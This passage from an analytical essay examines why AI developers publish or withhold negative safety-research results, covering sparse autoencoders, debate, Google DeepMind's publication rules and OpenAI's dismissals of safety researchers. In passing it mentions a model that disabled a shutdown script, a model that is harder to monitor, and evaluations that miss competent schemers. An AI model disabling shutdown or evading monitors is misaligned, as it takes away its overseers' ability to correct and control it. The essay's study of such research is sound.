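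OpenAI's alignment blog, which the company calls a lab notebook, has much the same purpose, but none of OpenAI's five cases comes from it. Four of the five date from 2023 or earlier, before the blog existed, so it is too early to judge what difference the blog makes.

### Clear tests and outside results

A team can keep adjusting a disappointing method for months if nothing shows that it has failed. An objective score and a baseline that is easy to run make that harder. Once the dense probe had scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, the SAE team could not claim that the sparse probes were better.

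Nearly all the negative results in the table involved a comparison of this kind, but this is partly true by definition. Deprioritisations are a fairer check because a team can cut back work without testing anything. Only two of the five, SAEs and BiDPO, came after a baseline performed better. The researchers who studied factual recall had no rival method to compare with theirs, and stopped because their hypotheses kept failing and they still could not interpret the neurons.

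A clear score doesn't settle what to do next. Smith and colleagues found it "unexpectedly hard" to decide how far results on practical tasks should change their minds. One success may be cherry-picked, one failure may come from a task that doesn't suit the method, and even several successes might not justify training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But a well-designed test is still useful after a method fails it, because others can use it to measure later versions. The team's example was an experiment on making models forget knowledge, which became part of SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. A researcher whose method failed may therefore still have a useful benchmark to publish.

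Negative results from other groups may also make it easier for a team to be the first to speak up. The team acknowledged that such results mattered to its decision on SAEs. In an exchange on X, Neel Nanda admitted that it was "kinda awkward" to present his overall change of mind together with one experiment that was only part of the reason for it. Without the other results, the team could still have published the experiment, but it would have had much less support for its claim that the field had over-invested.

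In other cases, researchers published without pointing to similar failures elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano did so in 2020 when they disclosed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the factual recall team did much the same in 2023. So outside results probably affect how much a team is willing to conclude more than whether it publishes.

The outside influence on the Gemini steering work was a sceptic, Ryan Greenblatt. Alex Turner, who wrote up the project with Kurzeja, had bet on the method and lost. He recalled noticing himself resist the truth as the bad results came in. He made himself say that he had been wrong and Greenblatt more right, and after that "it was all easier". This is one of the few direct accounts of what it is like to disclose a failure. Turner describes embarrassment as the obstacle and doesn't mention any objection from his employer.

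### Failures that involve commercial models

A company has less reason to object to disclosing a failure that doesn't involve its products. The SAE experiment used Gemma 2 and the factual recall project used Pythia, both openly available models. However, four of the ten negative results came from commercial models: debate with Gemini 1.5 Pro, BiDPO on Gemini 1.5, the weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4, and training the same model on refusals.

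The Gemini steering project reported a failure that was good news about the product. BiDPO failed because the new version of Gemini had become much better at following prompts. This disclosure looks like the hardest of these to explain because it named the product, but the researchers were also describing work they had done "a while back", and they didn't reveal what their internal client used the models for.

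The two Anthropic cases were also safe to publish because they involved an older model and training data the company had since replaced. When Anthropic reported the trial on Sonnet 4, it already had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had invented the method. When it admitted the weakness of training on refusals, it had already switched to better data. The debate experiment used a current model, but its disappointing result concerned debate rather than the model. None of the four cases gave customers much reason to choose a competitor's latest product.

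OpenAI, by contrast, reported in the month it released GPT-6 Astra that the model was substantially harder to monitor than the previous one. Researchers from several developers had publicly asked for this kind of disclosure in 2025, and system cards are where readers would look for it. The press had also raised the subject first. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

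Disclosure therefore doesn't strictly require low commercial sensitivity. Judging by these cases, a team can publish a failure involving a product if the findings reflect well on the product, the company has moved on, or outsiders already expect an answer.

### Team leads and what they gain

Any researcher on the SAE project could have reported the probing results, but only someone with authority over the team's direction could announce that it would do less of this work. Nanda, who runs the interpretability team, co-wrote the post with Rohin Shah, who helps write the safety team's research summaries, and others. Four of the five deprioritisations come from Nanda's team or from a summary that Shah co-wrote. The fifth, on BiDPO, concerned a single project.

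Nanda has also been unusually willing to describe his own change of mind. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he had already stopped expecting interpretability to achieve complete reverse-engineering, which the team dropped as its main goal five months later. Wiblin summarized the shift as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

Leadership turnover may help explain why OpenAI has not announced deprioritising any research directions. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. That October, Miles Brundage said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team, which he led, and moving its staff to other teams. When a team breaks up, some of its projects may end with no one left to explain why. This is a guess, because no list of those projects exists.

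Credibility is the clearest motive any of these leads has given. In the same interview, Nanda discussed the experiment in which Gemini disabled a shutdown script. He had thought the danger might be real, but the model turned out to be confused. Nanda wanted decision-makers to hear from his team when a demonstration "isn't actually that scary", so that they would believe the team when something was. He was talking about alarming behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to methods. People have more reason to believe a team when it reports that a method works if it has also admitted that another failed.

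Disclosure can also redirect other people's research, which was an explicit aim of the SAE post, and it can earn approval. An Alignment Forum moderator chose to feature the post and liked its combination of negative results, a deeper change of direction in response, and apparently good judgement about how large that change should be. Sam Marks thought the experiment revealed little about SAEs, but he still called it valuable and wrote that he was grateful for it. Journals seldom reward failures this way, though the post's warm reception doesn't show that its authors expected it.

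A reputation for openness can also help a company recruit. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that people at Anthropic seemed to share his view that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, so research on it should be public. He had talked to staff there for well over 20 hours before deciding. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

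### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Carlini left Google DeepMind mainly because getting papers approved there had become considerably harder over several years. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should avoid the promotional tone of press releases and the hedging of legal briefs. He wrote that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the company's leadership, praised his immediate managers and chose not to publish the details of his complaints.

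On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported a wider tightening of the rules. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other outlets summarised further details:

- Certain papers faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relates.
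- Researchers said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.
- In some cases the company blocked papers about vulnerabilities in other AI systems to avoid seeming hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

All these accounts rest on the same article, so they count as one report. According to a summary by Berkowitz, a blogger, Google DeepMind replied that the rules help researchers by making clear early which work they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

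Carlini's account is good evidence that the rules affected security research, and a paper on a model's vulnerabilities is often safety research too. The evidence on alignment and interpretability suggests that the rules didn't affect research in those areas. The SAE post came out in the same month as Carlini's account, and the team announced its larger change of goal that December. The August 2026 paper on training with debate described several variants that hadn't worked.

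Forum posts may get a lighter review than papers, or the company may not mind bad news about SAEs because competitors can't use it against Gemini. The public record doesn't show which. A finding that a safeguard in Gemini doesn't work would be a better test of the rules. Only one of Google DeepMind's ten cases, the admission that honeypot evaluations will probably miss very competent schemers, concerns a safety check that the company still relies on.

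### Withheld studies and dismissals at OpenAI

The reports about OpenAI mostly concern economics. In 2025, WIRED reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing its economic research team's negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The team lost at least two members. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

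Saunders's *AI Politics 13* summarises a 2026 New York Times report that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, had stopped or sidelined five research projects. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT's users, differences between cities and rural areas, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. This claim came from anonymous sources. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". An anonymous source said the company's rule was not to publish anything about a problem until it had a solution.

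If OpenAI had applied that rule to safety research, Barnes and Christiano could not have published a 2020 post saying they had no fix. The company was much younger then, so its later admission about Astra, for which it also lacked a complete remedy, is a stronger counterexample. None of these reports describes OpenAI suppressing a negative result about a safety method.

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published research on people who regretted personal decisions they had delegated to Claude. Anthropic also reported that junior engineers who used its coding tool didn't finish tasks much faster and understood their work less well. He doesn't consider Anthropic fully transparent. An internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak, and he thinks the company publishes bad results partly to build its brand.

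In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. They denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company and said they had received no written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled.

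OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the decisions to fire three safety researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust, including conduct the researchers had left out of their public letter. In that letter, the researchers warned that the company's public handling of the matter could have a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

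Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and OpenAI's remaining staff may not be able to either. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, so the denial can't reassure employees much. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has reported that OpenAI blocked a paper because of it. But many of the 23 disclosures depended on someone writing an optional post, and people who are unsure of the rules may not write one.

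### The missing cases

All the conditions so far come from published failures. To learn whether a condition helped disclosure, one would also need to know how common it was among unpublished failures. Four of the ten published negative results came from commercial models. The table shows two hypothetical histories that would both produce this record.

| | Failures on commercial models | Share published | Other failures | Share published |
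|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 20 | 20% | 30 | 20% |
| Second history | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

The public record doesn't show whether commercial sensitivity affects which failures developers disclose, because it leaves out the unpublished ones. Suppose developers had 50 failures and published ten, four on commercial models and six others. If 20 of the 50 involved commercial models, commercial sensitivity made no difference to the chance of publication. If 40 did, a failure that didn't involve a product was six times as likely to be published. The public record would be the same in both cases. The same problem applies to venues, baselines and team leads.

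Former employees could fill in some of the missing cases, but they may have signed agreements that discourage it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google DeepMind staff in Britain protested in the autumn of 2026 against a contract clause that bars them from criticising the company for life. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and a spokesperson said new contracts would no longer extend it beyond employment, but existing contracts did not change. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety, but disclosing an abandoned research project would seldom qualify.

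### Possible remedies

In other fields, announcing a test in advance has the best record for getting negative results published. Psychologists who use registered reports publish far more negative results than those who publish in the usual way. A safety team could do something similar by recording in advance the task, the baseline, the score that would count as failure and a date for publishing the outcome. OpenAI's debate team did part of this when it decided beforehand what would count as a negative result. Turner's lost bet had a somewhat similar effect, because he couldn't quietly revise his prediction.

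The plan would have to allow for changes. After its first disappointing results, the SAE team trained new SAEs on chat data to make the comparison fairer, which a rigid plan might have prevented. Under a flexible plan, the team could have recorded the change and reported both versions. Advance announcements also don't help with projects that end gradually without a final test. A team could cover those by regularly listing what it has stopped working on, as Google DeepMind did for the science of deep learning in 2024.

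Google DeepMind's publication rules, as the company defends them, somewhat resemble those for a registered report, since both require an early decision on whether a study can be published. But a journal that accepts a registered report promises to publish the study whatever the outcome. Google DeepMind's early approval carries no such promise if the Financial Times's sources are right that the company held back work in which its models did worse.

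Drug companies withheld the results of failed trials for decades. Reforms after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx forced them to disclose more, although Saunders notes that compliance is still partial. Those reforms would be difficult to copy because a drug trial has a defined start, a fixed question and a regulator waiting for the answer, while most AI safety projects have none of these. A disclosure rule would be easier to apply to tests of safeguards in released models than to exploratory research.

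Short write-ups take much less work than papers, so they may lead researchers to report failures they would otherwise never write up. In Franco and colleagues' study of social science experiments, most null results went unpublished because nobody wrote them up. But no one has measured whether short formats increase the share of failures that AI developers publish.

Outside evaluators could report failures that a company would prefer to leave out. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, but not to information about the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.
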